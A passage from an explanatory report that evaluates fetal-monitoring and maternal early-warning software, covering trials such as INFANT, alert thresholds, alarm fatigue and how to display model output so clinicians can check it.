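| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 54.0% | 61.4% |
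| Sensitivity | 49.3% | 61.7% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 61.2% |

The gains in correct predictions and sensitivity were too large to put down to chance and appeared among midwives, obstetricians and trainees. The small rise in specificity could have been due to chance. Clinicians also agreed with one another more when they had the model, but this is not a benefit in itself because people who see the same output may all make the same mistake.

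The model was significantly more accurate than assisted clinicians in every pH range except the lowest, below 7.05, where there was no significant difference. Clinicians and the model disagreed in 34.6% of assessments, and the model was right in 67.5% of those disagreements.

The disagreements also show how much help went to waste. With the model's analysis on screen, clinicians seem to have disagreed with it in 31.6% of cases, compared with 41.0% without it. (The paper has these two figures the other way round, but then they do not average out to its overall 34.6%.) The model was right in 66.6% of the assisted disagreements:

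correct model answers rejected = 31.6% × 0.666 ≈ 21.0% of assisted readings

wrong model answers rejected = 31.6% × 0.334 ≈ 10.6% of assisted readings

Assisted clinicians were wrong in 38.6% of their readings, and in more than half of these errors the model had favoured the correct answer. If they had always adopted its answer, they would have been right about 72% of the time. Some of these errors may come from the display. The researchers counted any probability above 50% as a prediction of acidaemia, but the screen labelled everything from 30% to 80% as "moderate" risk, which gave clinicians little indication of whether the model predicted acidaemia.

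These results do not justify a unit letting DeepCTG 1.0 decide. The researchers had already validated the model on the public Czech dataset from which they drew the 100 cases. It may do less well on traces from another hospital, and its lead over the clinicians is the finding most likely to be affected.

The task was also unlike work on a labour ward. Half of the babies had acidaemia, compared with about a fifth in the full Czech dataset. Participants who got feedback after every case could have noticed this and become readier to predict trouble. If their sensitivity and specificity nevertheless stayed the same in 1,000 labours with 100 affected babies, the results would be:

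| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Affected babies flagged | 49 | 62 |
| Healthy babies flagged | 372 | 349 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 15% |

That would be a real improvement, but about 85% of the flags would still be false.

The participants saw recordings of only the last 45 minutes before birth. Staff cannot identify this period in a real labour, and a warning so late may leave little time to act. The researchers left out caesareans because they could not tell how long before the birth those recordings had ended. This was reasonable, but it removed many of the labours in which staff had faced the decision the software is meant to improve. Participants also saw the baby's birth weight, which staff can only estimate during labour.

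Ben M'Barek and colleagues conclude that the model could improve detection without adding false positives, which might lead to unnecessary interventions. However, the participants only predicted a blood result and did not have to decide on a caesarean or explain it to a mother, so the effect on interventions is unknown. Two of the researchers own shares in Genos Care, the company they list as their affiliation, though the study received no outside funding.

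An earlier, smaller study found a larger gain. According to Ben M'Barek and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy in reading 204 traces rose from 46% to 70% when they had the analysis from a program called Omniview-SisPorto. Researchers later tested the program in a randomised trial, which found much weaker evidence of a benefit.

### Before-and-after studies in Malawi and Portugal

The most striking result for fetal monitoring software comes from Area 25 Community Hospital in Lilongwe, Malawi, which handles about 7,500 births a year. Baylor College of Medicine's *AI used to reduce intrapartum stillbirths and early neonatal deaths in Malawi* compares outcomes in the six months before and after the hospital introduced continuous CTG with automated interpretation. Stillbirths during labour and early newborn deaths fell by about 75%, while caesareans rose slightly.

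PeriGen, which makes the system, supplied the software and technical support. Texas Children's Hospital and the United Nations Population Fund's Malawi office paid for the study, and the researchers declared no conflict of interest.

A fall that large would be important if the software caused it, but several things changed at once. The hospital gained monitors and staff training along with the automated interpretation. Continuous monitoring had been very limited in Malawi because each midwife looks after so many women. Michael Belfort, who chairs Baylor's obstetrics department, credits the monitoring "along with enhanced quality of care". Changes in staffing or in which women came to the hospital could also have affected the death rate between one half-year and the next. To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need a comparison group of women or hospitals with the same monitors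 and training but no automated interpretation.

Even if the software did save lives in Lilongwe, a hospital in a richer country could not expect a similar effect. Jeffrey Wilkinson, who works on the project, estimates that between 2% and 6% of babies in Malawi die around the time of birth. In the British and Irish INFANT trial, fewer than 0.03% died. Software may also do more good where midwives have many women to watch and little training in reading traces.

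*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* (2025), a review, describes a large observational study at a Portuguese hospital that used the Omniview-SisPorto program. Over 14 years, rates of brain injury from oxygen shortage and of caesareans fell significantly. The hospital's staff, training and guidelines could also have changed in that time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the program.

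### INFANT

*Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) reports by far the largest randomised test of decision support in labour. The researchers recruited 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in Britain and Ireland between January 2010 and August 2013. The women were at least 35 weeks pregnant, and their clinicians had already decided they needed continuous CTG.

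All 24 units used Guardian, a K2 Medical Systems product that displays the trace and other labour records. Guardian randomly assigned each woman to care with or without K2's decision-support software. In the first group, the software analysed the trace and raised a blue, yellow or red alert depending on how serious the abnormality looked, but gave no advice on what to do. In the other group, the software still ran, but staff could not see its alerts.

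A team at each hospital taught its colleagues to use the software, but the trial provided no extra training in how to respond to an abnormal trace. Staff knew which women had the alerts.

The main outcome combined deaths, neonatal encephalopathy that needed cooling, and neonatal unit stays of at least 48 hours among babies who showed signs of compromise at birth. The researchers excluded 1,020 women, mostly because consent forms were missing or incomplete, and had results for 46,614 babies.

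| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Babies | 23,263 | 23,351 |
| Stillbirth during labour | 1 | 2 |
| Death within 28 days | 6 | 4 |
| Encephalopathy treated by cooling | 18 | 21 |
| Neonatal unit stay after signs of compromise | 147 | 144 |
| Any of these | 172 (0.7%) | 171 (0.7%) |

The risk ratio (the risk of a poor outcome with alerts divided by the risk without them) was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). This result is compatible with anything from about 1.3 fewer to 1.8 more poor outcomes per 1,000 births with alerts. Brocklehurst and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of poor outcomes, and an effect that large is very unlikely.

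The result is much less informative about the worst outcomes. Neonatal unit stays made up 85% of the total, and only 13 babies died. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2018) accept in their full report, *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour*, that the trial could not rule out even large differences in deaths or cerebral palsy.

The alerts did not reduce interventions either. Caesareans made up 24.4% of births with alerts and 23.8% without, and the share of births using forceps or suction was also about the same. Researchers could score parents' questionnaires on development at age two for 6,707 children, and the average score was 98.0 with alerts and 97.2 without. The evidence on development is weaker because only 56% of the families who received the questionnaire returned it.

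Staff behaved slightly differently when they had the alerts. They tested the acidity of blood from the baby's scalp in 10.3% of labours, compared with 9.5% without alerts, and the software recorded fewer repeated yellow alerts. The extra blood tests suggest that some clinicians noticed the alerts and checked them. The procedure is invasive, so without better outcomes the extra tests are a small drawback.

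The researchers counted how often staff identified themselves to the bedside system by thumbprint, because some people had feared that midwives would leave women alone more often if software was monitoring the trace. The rate was about 4.2 times an hour in both groups.

NIHR, the public research body that funded the trial, suggested in its summary that maternity units look for other ways to improve recognition and decision-making rather than invest in systems of this kind.

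### What happened in the worst cases

The trial was based on the idea that much poor care results from staff failing to recognise an abnormal trace, and that software that points out abnormalities should therefore help. To check this idea, a senior obstetrician, a neonatologist and a midwife reviewed the notes of 71 babies with severe acidaemia and a poor outcome.

The panel judged that poor care had probably affected the outcome in 27 of the 71 cases (38%). These included 14 of the 35 babies whose mothers had the alerts and 13 of the 36 others. Brocklehurst and colleagues concluded that most of the preventable harm seemed to occur after staff had recognised the abnormality but failed to make the right decision. An alert about an abnormality that staff had already recognised would not have prevented this harm.

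A later paper on the same 71 babies, *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes* (Steer, Kovar and colleagues, 2018), complicates this account. The researchers rated the software's reading of each trace from 0 to 10 and considered it completely valid in only 24 cases. The reading scored 6 or less in 28 cases, most often because the software had missed decelerations. The software also missed reduced variability and contractions that came too often.

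Steer and colleagues found substandard care in 45 cases, or 63%. This is well above the earlier 38%, perhaps because it includes poor care that did not change the outcome. By either measure, the alerts did not make substandard care less common.

The software therefore failed to recognise some sick babies, and staff failed to act on some traces they knew to be abnormal. The panel reviewed only births that had gone badly, so it could not tell how often an alert had led someone to prevent harm. Reviewers also tend to judge care more harshly when they know that a baby was injured.

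A maternity unit should examine its own serious cases before buying software. If staff usually recognised the abnormal trace but waited too long for a doctor or an operating theatre, software that reads traces better will not solve the problem.

### Objections to INFANT

Critics have faulted the trial's design, the software and the training. One is Robert Keith, the director of K2 Medical Systems, who is listed among the trial's authors. *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, a commentary by Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017), cites an article in which Keith calls the design flawed.

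The main criticism of the design is that the same staff cared for women in both groups. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* argues that clinicians may have learned from the alerts and then read traces better without them. Clinicians may also have been more careful because they were in a study. Both effects would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it should.

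Brocklehurst and colleagues had foreseen that clinicians might learn from the alerts and give better care to women in both groups. Randomising whole hospitals would have avoided this problem, but too few had the Guardian system. The researchers also expected some clinicians to remain poor at recognising patterns however much they practised, and these clinicians should still have done better with the alerts. Deaths were less common than predicted, as expected if care had improved in both groups, but the prediction may have been too high. Learning could have hidden a small benefit, but only a great deal of it could have hidden a large benefit completely.

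The criticism of the software is stronger. The software considered only the trace and ignored fever, slow progress and meconium, the baby's first stool, which can be a sign of distress when it appears in the waters. It also missed many abnormalities in the cases that mattered most, and an expert who audited a sample of its red alerts found only 58% valid. INFANT is therefore good evidence against that product and weaker evidence against a more accurate model. But a supplier that makes this argument still has to show that its own model improves outcomes, which better accuracy on old recordings does not establish.

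Frasch and colleagues argue that researchers should look for better signals from the baby, such as more detailed heart recordings or brain activity. Two of them have applied for patents on such methods.

Ben M'Barek and colleagues list staff's lack of training in the system among the INFANT trial's limitations. More training might well have helped, but a hospital that buys such software is likely to introduce it much as the trial did, with a short course passed on from colleague to colleague. INFANT measured what the software achieves under those conditions, and a unit that expects better results should be able to say what it will do differently.

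Commercial bias is unlikely to explain the disappointing result. Two of the researchers held shares in K2 Medical Systems, which one of them had founded, so they had more to gain from a success.

### The trial with fetal ECG

The other large trial tested Omniview-SisPorto, the program used in the Portuguese hospital. In *Central fetal monitoring with and without computer analysis*, Nunes, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues randomly assigned 7,730 women at five British hospitals between 2011 and 2014 to either computer analysis with real-time alerts or traces read by staff by eye. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* overlooks this trial when it states that INFANT's program was the only one of its kind to have been through a large randomised trial.

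The program could also analyse the fetal electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical signal of the baby's heart, which staff record through an electrode on the baby's scalp. Changes in the signal's shape can indicate that the baby is short of oxygen. Staff could use ECG analysis in both groups, so the trial measured the effect of the computer analysis and alerts rather than the ECG itself.

Unlike INFANT's software, this program came with guidance on what to do. *A randomised clinical trial of intrapartum fetal monitoring with computer analysis* (Ayres-de-Campos, Ugwumadu and colleagues, 2010), the trial's protocol, published before recruitment began, sets out that guidance. For a red alert, staff were to consider correcting the cause of the oxygen shortage at once or delivering the baby immediately. For contractions that came too often, they were to consider reducing oxytocin. Clinicians remained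 free to decide whether to follow these suggestions. The University of Porto, the trial's main sponsor, receives royalties from sales of the program.

The main outcome was metabolic acidosis, a severe form of acidaemia in which cord pH is below 7.05 and the blood has used up much of its capacity to neutralise acid. It affected 16 babies with computer analysis (0.40%) and 22 without (0.58%), a risk ratio of 0.69. The confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 1.31, so the program might have prevented almost two-thirds of cases or increased them by almost a third. Obstetric interventions did not differ significantly between the groups.

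The trial was too small because metabolic acidosis turned out to be much rarer than expected. For a rare outcome, a rough formula gives the number of women needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates in the two groups, and 7.85 is the constant for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers had expected a fall from 2.8% to 1.8%, which requires about 3,600 women per group. At the actual rate of 0.58%, detecting the same proportional fall would have required about 17,000 per group.

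INFANT also recorded metabolic acidosis and found slightly more cases with alerts than without (148 compared with 131), though about four in ten babies had no usable result. Weighting the two trials by their precision gives a combined risk ratio of about 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.85 to 1.32. The programs differed, so this estimate is only a rough guide, but it shows no sign of a substantial benefit from either.

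### Outcome trials in 2026

As of early December 2026, no randomised trial appears to have reported whether a modern trained model improves outcomes when staff use it in labour. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, a review published in August, notes that studies of models for labour and delivery usually report how well the models separate high-risk from low-risk cases, without evidence that acting on the predictions helps anyone.

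Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, lists a randomised trial at a single hospital that compares computer and visual analysis of traces in labour. The trial's main aim is to find out whether the software leads to more obstetric interventions. Fit4Labour, the Oxford tool for assessing women at the start of labour, had only reached usability testing when Tome and colleagues published their results in July. *Tommy's Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Carter, Anumba and colleagues, 2026) reports a feasibility study of another British maternity tool, carried out to prepare for a randomised trial.

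Decision support has also had disappointing results outside the labour ward. *Digital Health Interventions in Emergency Obstetric and Newborn Care Services* describes a three-country test of an app that helped health workers assess and treat women with high blood pressure during home visits. Among 69,330 pregnancies, adverse outcomes did not differ significantly between areas with and without the app.

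A single hospital is too small to test whether software prevents serious harm in labour. Among 46,614 babies in INFANT, the panel found 27 severe cases, about one in 1,700, in which better care would probably have changed the outcome. By the formula above, a trial would need about 81,000 women in each group to show that software had halved that rate.

Smaller trials can still be useful if they record what happens between the alert and the birth. Researchers could measure how soon a senior clinician reviews the trace, whether staff reduce oxytocin when contractions come too often, and how long an urgent delivery takes to arrange. These delays are far more common than brain injuries. Alerts that do not shorten them are unlikely to prevent the resulting injuries.

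## Setting alerts that staff can answer

An alert can speed up care only if someone has time to answer it. Most models produce a score, such as a 12% probability of acidaemia, and the software raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold. A lower threshold catches more sick babies and mothers, but it also sends staff to more healthy ones. The threshold determines how much work the model creates, so a unit should not simply accept the supplier's setting.

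### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose p is the probability that a baby is affected. M is the harm an alert would prevent if the baby is affected, and F is the harm a false alarm would do if not. An alert is worth raising when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

This is true whenever p is above F / (F + M). If a unit considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold should be 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The 50% threshold that Ben M’Barek and colleagues used to score DeepCTG 1.0 gives the two errors equal weight. That is reasonable for evaluating a model, but few maternity units would accept it when caring for a woman in labour.

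M includes only the harm that the alert would prevent, so it is small if staff have usually spotted the problem already, however serious the condition. F depends on how staff respond, since a second look at a trace takes minutes but an unnecessary caesarean is major surgery. A unit might therefore set a low threshold for asking a midwife to look again and a much higher one for calling an obstetrician. The formula also relies on the model's probabilities being accurate for the unit's own patients, because a model that overstates risk will alert too often at any threshold.

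Ready-made scoring systems have this choice built in. *Early warning systems for identifying severe maternal outcomes* compared 21 of them in 2,560 women with suspected or confirmed infection. Four had a sensitivity of 88% or more for the most severe outcomes linked to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two had a specificity of at least 90%, but no system met both thresholds, so a unit that adopts one is also choosing between more missed cases and more false alarms.

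The formula uses a fixed F, but each extra false alarm does more harm when staff are already busy, because a midwife has to leave another woman to answer it. A unit therefore also needs to estimate how many alerts to expect.

### False alarms in 1,000 labours

In INFANT, about 115 in every 1,000 babies with a recorded cord pH had a pH below 7.15. The table applies that rate to the results of the DeepCTG reader study, instead of the 100 in every 1,000 assumed earlier.

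| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Affected babies flagged (of 115) | 57 | 71 |
| Affected babies missed | 58 | 44 |
| Healthy babies flagged (of 885) | 366 | 343 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 17% |

The higher rate makes little difference, and about five flags in six would still be false even with the model's help.

A real unit's figures will differ because the study's cases were unlike ordinary labours. The rate of 115 is also uncertain because 38% of the babies in INFANT had no recorded pH. If staff were more likely to test babies they were worried about, the true rate would be lower.

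Repeated checks could produce more false alarms. Clinicians in the study judged each labour once, but staff on a ward reassess the trace every hour. If each of six hourly readings had the assisted clinicians' specificity of 61.2% and the errors were independent, only 5% of healthy babies (0.612⁶) would get through labour without a false alarm. Errors on the same baby are not independent, so the real share would be higher, but false alarms would still accumulate. INFANT's software, which analysed the trace continuously, raised at least one alert for 97.5% of women.

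### Alerts per hour for twelve women

INFANT's alert rates give a rough idea of the workload on a ward monitoring twelve women at once. Brocklehurst and colleagues reported the hourly rate for each colour only among women who had at least one alert of that colour, so the last column is the product of the first two columns and 12, the number of women.

| Alert | Women with at least one | Hourly rate in those women | Expected per hour for 12 women |
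|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (mild) | 97.1% | 1.06 | 12.4 |
| Yellow (moderate) | 74.5% | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| Red (severe) | 10.8% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Any colour | 97.5% | 1.37 | 16.0 |

The ward would get an alert of some colour about every four minutes, but a red one only every five or six hours. If each alert took five minutes to check, the 16 alerts in an hour would take 80 minutes of staff time, which is more than one person could provide. Checking only the yellow and red alerts would take about 16 minutes an hour. The number of alerts differed significantly between INFANT's hospitals, so a unit should repeat this calculation with its own rates.

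Many of the red alerts were false. Philip Steer, an obstetrician and one of the trial's investigators, examined the last red alert in 473 readable traces and judged 276 of them (58%) valid. The mother's heart rate had triggered 128 of the others (27% of the total), misread accelerations 36 (8%) and other causes 33 (7%). If 58% of red alerts are valid, the ward of twelve would get a valid one every nine or ten hours.

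These are one expert's judgements. The last alert before birth may also be more likely than earlier ones to come from the mother's pulse, because monitors often pick it up while she is pushing. "Valid" here means the trace was worrying, not that the baby had acidaemia, so the 58% can't be compared with the 17% above.

When a monitor switches from the baby's heartbeat to the mother's, the recording can look like a severe fall in the baby's heart rate. Raising the threshold would not reliably remove the alerts this causes, so the unit has to check the signal before the model scores it.

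### Four ways to reduce the number of alerts

A unit can often reduce interruptions without changing the model, but each method adds a delay or a risk.

| Method | Example | Delay or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered alerts | Blue stays on the screen, yellow goes to the midwife, and red also pages a doctor | Staff may stop looking at the lowest tier and miss a slow decline |
| Persistence rule | The software alerts only if an abnormality lasts 30 minutes | Staff hear about a real emergency up to 30 minutes late |
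| Suppression of repeats | After a midwife answers a yellow alert, the software holds back further yellow ones for 30 minutes | Staff may not notice that the baby is getting worse, unless a red alert can still get through |
| Routing to a named person | The alert goes to the midwife caring for that woman | Nobody responds if she is in theatre, unless the alert passes to a deputy after a set time |

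A persistence rule is the most dangerous of these for a baby in labour. The median time from the last red alert to birth in INFANT was 58 minutes, so a 30-minute rule would have used up about half that time. For a quarter of the women the gap was 13 minutes or less, so staff would not have received that alert before the birth. Long persistence rules suit slow changes such as reduced variability, but not a prolonged deceleration, which NICE classes as red after three minutes.

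### The Michigan paging system

Maternal early warning systems have the same problem, and two American hospitals have published detailed figures on how they dealt with it. At the University of Michigan, software called AlertWatch OB reads data from bedside monitors and health records every minute and pages clinicians. *Use of a novel electronic maternal surveillance system to generate automated alerts* (Klumpner, Kountanis and colleagues, 2018) describes how the hospital set its alerts.

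The software shows black alerts for milder problems and red ones for more serious problems on a screen that covers the whole unit. Only flashing red alerts, the most serious kind, lead to a page. Their triggers include a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 85 or at least 160, and a heart rate of 130 or more. The software first pages the woman's nurse, after a ten-minute delay that gives the nurse time to notice the problem without a page. If a repeat measurement confirms the abnormality, the software pages the doctors. If nobody repeats the measurement within 30 minutes, it pages the doctors anyway, with a request to check. For severe anaemia, it immediately pages the nurse, obstetricians and anaesthetists.

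Over 91 days in 2017, the obstetric doctors covering 64 rooms received 947 pages, or one every 2.3 hours. Nurses received 1,180, or one every 59 hours for a nurse looking after two rooms. High blood pressure caused almost half of the pages.

The hospital could store every monitor reading in 34 of the rooms, so the researchers could compare the pages with the abnormal readings that led to them. They used the Maternal Early Warning Criteria, a list of abnormal signs that call for urgent bedside review. The second row below is calculated from their counts for each sign.

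| Rule | Readings or pages per day in 34 rooms |
|---|---|
| Any reading that meets the Maternal Early Warning Criteria | 150.2 |
| The same, without low oxygen and slow heart rate | 88.7 |
| Only readings that meet the flashing red limits | 46.7 |
| Pages to obstetric doctors after nurse checks, delays and other exclusions | 6.3 |

Doctors covering these rooms received a page about every four hours, but would have received one about every ten minutes if every reading that met the criteria had led to a page.

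Some of the methods behind that reduction carry risks. The hospital stopped paging for low oxygen and slow heart rate because most users felt these readings were false, but Klumpner and colleagues do not report an audit to confirm this. A woman with a blood clot in her lungs can have low oxygen, and staff would now have to notice it on the screen. The software also sends no pages while a woman is pushing, because effort raises her pulse and blood pressure. This is reasonable in Michigan, where a nurse is usually at the bedside during that stage, but it would be much riskier in a unit without one-to-one care.

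Klumpner and colleagues did not measure whether the system helped mothers or how many emergencies it missed. They acknowledge that little is known about the effects of the delay before doctors are paged, and that staff could come to rely on the software instead of watching the patient.

### Agreeing a limit first

The maternity unit at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford began by setting the number of alerts its staff would tolerate at fewer than ten a day. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System (E-MEWS)* (Padilla, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital adjusted the rules while hiding the alerts from staff.

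The standard criteria produced up to 30 alerts a day, most of them triggered by false readings from movement or pushing. Adding a 15-minute delay between abnormal readings did not reduce the alerts enough. The team then required at least two abnormal signs within 30 minutes, which cut alerts to nine a day or fewer. About 30% of the remaining alerts came from inconsistent urine measurements, so the team removed urine output from the criteria.

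Padilla and colleagues report a final average of 7.2 alerts a day, but their total of 2,643 alerts over 2019 and 2020 works out to 3.6 a day, so one of these figures or the dates must be wrong. Both averages are within the agreed limit.

Agreeing on a limit early helps because the unit then has to find out why it is getting too many alerts. Stanford found that faulty measurements were a cause, and removing those carries little risk. Requiring two abnormal signs before an alert is riskier, since a woman with dangerously high blood pressure but no other abnormal sign might not trigger one. Padilla and colleagues say it is unclear whether their changes made the system less able to detect critical illness. Before adopting a rule like this, a unit should apply it to the records of its own past emergencies and count how many it would have missed. If every rule that keeps alerts within the limit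 misses too many emergencies, the unit needs more staff to answer alerts.

Hospitals can also limit the load on staff by monitoring women for a shorter time. A hospital in Madrid used an early warning system only in the first two hours after birth. Ibáñez-Lorente, Casans-Francés and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of a maternal early warning system during early postpartum*, report that it was triggered in 75 of 1,166 women, or about one in 16. A single abnormal sign was enough to call an obstetrician, and the number of calls might have been unmanageable if the system had also covered labour.

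### Alarm fatigue and the signs of a wrong threshold

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly to alerts, or to ignore them, after too many false or unimportant ones. Klumpner and colleagues say that it depends on the number, severity and accuracy of the alerts and on how busy the staff are. They do not know what rate of paging causes it, so neither Michigan's rate nor Stanford's limit is a proven safe level. Averages can also be misleading, because a nurse caring for the sickest women will get far more alerts than her colleagues.

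Muted alerts and replies that get slower over several weeks are early signs of fatigue. A high reply rate does not rule out fatigue. Stanford's nurses acknowledged more than 99% of alerts, but Padilla and colleagues caution that people can acknowledge a message without reading it.

The content of the replies is more informative. In 68% of cases, the nurse replied that a doctor already knew or that she had already given treatment. These alerts probably added little, though they would have mattered if everyone had overlooked the problem. In 28%, she said she would tell a doctor. These alerts are the most likely to have changed care, but nobody checked whether she did. Another 3% went to nurses who were not looking after the woman, which is a routing fault unrelated to the threshold.

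A rising caesarean rate is a more serious sign, particularly if babies are no healthier at birth, but it takes a long time to detect. A unit with 4,500 births a year and a caesarean rate of 24% would perform about 90 caesareans a month, and that number could easily vary between 74 and 106 by chance. The unit would need about a year of data before and after the change to detect a rise of two percentage points. It can learn sooner by reviewing each caesarean that followed an alert to check whether the alert was valid.

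A threshold can also be too high. Staff may be pleased to get few alerts, so the unit has to look for this error by checking whether women and babies who became seriously ill had triggered an alert beforehand.

### Tests of sepsis and haemorrhage alerts

In *Comparing the Performance of a Novel Maternal Sepsis Screening Score to Clinician Judgement*, Chen, Henderson and colleagues (2026) compared a live sepsis alert with clinicians' judgement at a Pittsburgh hospital. They reviewed 208 cases from 2024 in which the alert had fired or a clinician had started tests and treatment for sepsis. The alert alone was right in 25% of cases, and clinicians alone were right in 52%. Normal labour or a caesarean in progress accounted for 28% of the false alerts, and heavy bleeding after birth for another 20%.

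The alert may still have been useful. It coincided with the clinicians' suspicion in only seven cases. If the three groups do not overlap, the published percentages imply that about 120 women had only the alert and about 30 of them had sepsis. Clinicians might have recognised those cases later anyway, and the study could not show whether the alert led to earlier treatment.

No randomised trial of a sepsis or haemorrhage prediction alert in maternity care appears to have reported results by early December 2026, but Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee is running one on haemorrhage. Better prediction would be useful. In *Widely Used, but Does it Deliver?*, Meka, Stevenson and colleagues (2026) tested a common haemorrhage risk score on 5,540 deliveries and found an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.69 for heavy blood loss and transfusion.

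The Vanderbilt trial plans to include 10,000 women, according to CenterWatch's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage*, a copy of its public registration. All of them are rated as usual at low, medium or high risk of haemorrhage. For one of the two groups being compared, the record system also shows a probability from a model that uses 21 factors and updates during labour. If the probability is above 3%, clinicians get an alert, which they are free to ignore, recommending preventive steps such as a drug that helps blood to clot.

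By the formula above, a 3% threshold implies that a miss is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable for a preventive drug, but it would be hard to justify for surgery.

The trial began in January 2025 and should finish in July 2027. TrialX listed a trial with the same title as still recruiting in May 2026. The alert comes with recommended treatments, which addresses one weakness of INFANT, whose software gave no advice on what to do. But as in INFANT, the same staff are likely to treat women in both groups, which could hide part of any benefit.

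## Showing an opaque model's output so that clinicians can check it

Whoever responds to an alert has to judge whether it is right. A midwife can't follow an opaque model's calculation, but she can check its inputs, what the software marked on the trace and how often similar outputs have been correct.

### What a clinician can check

The stretch of trace that the model scored is the best thing to show first, with the mother's pulse beside it. A midwife can then see whether the monitor picked up the mother's heart rate instead of the baby's, or lost contact. Picking up the mother's pulse was a common cause of false red alerts in INFANT, so this check could expose many of them.

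She can then look at the features the software marked and decide whether she agrees, for example, that a dip is a deceleration. She should also look for decelerations it left unmarked, because labels can draw attention away from the rest of the trace.

Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, recommends a similar routine for automatic ultrasound measurements. The sonographer confirms that the calipers (the on-screen markers that the machine measures between) are on the correct landmarks, that the image shows the correct plane and that the value is plausible. Smit, Lap and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Add‐On Instrument in Fetal Ultrasound*, surveyed 151 people who perform fetal scans in the Netherlands. Of the 101 who used AI, 66 volunteered that they often had to move the calipers. Smit and colleagues suspect that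 some of these corrections reflect a wish to feel in control. A unit could test this by storing each automatic value with the final one and checking which was more accurate.

A stated probability is harder to check, because staff cannot tell from one birth whether a 12% risk of acidaemia was correct. They need a record of what happened to earlier babies with similar scores.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Of the babies it assigns a 10% risk, about 10% should be affected. The table shows a hypothetical model that sorts 1,000 labours at each of two hospitals into three levels of risk.

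| Stated risk | Labours | Affected at hospital A | Affected at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 (5%) | 15 (2.5%) |
| 15% | 300 | 45 (15%) | 24 (8%) |
| 40% | 100 | 40 (40%) | 25 (25%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 | 64 |

The model is calibrated at hospital A but overstates every risk at hospital B. Its AUC would be about 0.73 at A and 0.74 at B, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks affected babies above unaffected ones. An AUC quoted by a supplier is therefore not evidence of calibration.

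Suppose both hospitals set their alert threshold at 10%. At hospital B, all 300 babies with a stated risk of 15% would trigger alerts, although only 8% of them are affected, which is below the threshold.

Calibration can also fail by underestimating risk. *External validation of QUiPP App in three independent European cohorts* tested an app that predicts preterm birth in women with symptoms. The app tended to underestimate the risk of birth within a week, an error the paper calls slight. In one cohort the calibration intercept, a measure of overall bias, was 0.63. On the usual definition, the true odds were then about 1.9 times the stated odds (e^0.63), so a stated risk of 5% would mean a true risk of about 9%. In another cohort the intercept was 0.99, which would turn 5% into about 12%. Differences of this size might matter to a doctor deciding whether to admit a woman.

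A display can show the score beside local outcomes for women with similar scores, for example "of 240 women here with scores of 8% to 12%, 31 had an affected baby". Very high scores are rare, so a small unit may need to pool its records with other hospitals that use the same equipment.

### What different displays help a busy reader catch

| Display | What a reader can catch quickly | What it can hide |
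|---|---|---|
| Category, such as "amber" | A clash with her own grade | How close the case is to the next category |
| Probability, such as 12% | A borderline case, or a rise since the last check | A poor signal or poor calibration behind an exact-looking number |
| Highlighted features | A mark on noise, or a deceleration with no mark | Anything else that affected the score |
| Text explanation | A statement that contradicts the woman's notes | Errors in fluent wording that she has no time to read closely |

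A category suits someone covering several rooms, but only if the categories are narrower than the "moderate" band on the DeepCTG website. For a trace in labour, a sensible default is to show the category, the number and its recent trend together, with the marked trace directly below and text available on request.

No published trial appears to have compared these formats in maternity care, but Rigshospitalet, a university hospital in Copenhagen, has registered two relevant trials. One of them, *Does AI Make Clinicians More Appropriately Confident?*, began in February 2026 and is due to include 125 doctors. The doctors judge written cases with ultrasound images of the cervix before and after seeing an AI prediction of preterm birth, shown either as a yes or no or as a percentage risk. The researchers want to know which format brings doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy.

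Rigshospitalet's *Human-AI Collaborative Intelligence for Improving Fetal Flow Management* plans to randomise 92 clinicians who interpret Doppler images, which show blood flow in the umbilical cord and the baby's brain. One group receives AI feedback with explanations. Participants choose where on the image to measure the flow and decide whether the resulting curve is good enough to guide treatment. Neither trial appears to have published results by early December 2026.

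Surveys of what clinicians like are a poor substitute for testing whether they can find a model's errors. In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) showed three maternal health cases to 14 health professionals in Bangladesh, three of whom worked in obstetrics and gynaecology. They preferred a display that combined written rules with a ranking of the most influential inputs in 30 of 42 responses, and the score alone in two. They did not have to find an error, so the survey cannot show which display would help them do so.

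The model's most influential input was a healthcare-access score that the researchers had generated and added to the data. Even an accurate ranking of the inputs a model relies on does not show that the model should rely on them.

### Why a plausible explanation can be wrong

For a simple model such as DeepCTG 1.0, a list of what each measurement contributed fully describes the calculation. A deep network has no such list, so its explanation often comes from a second program that approximates the network.

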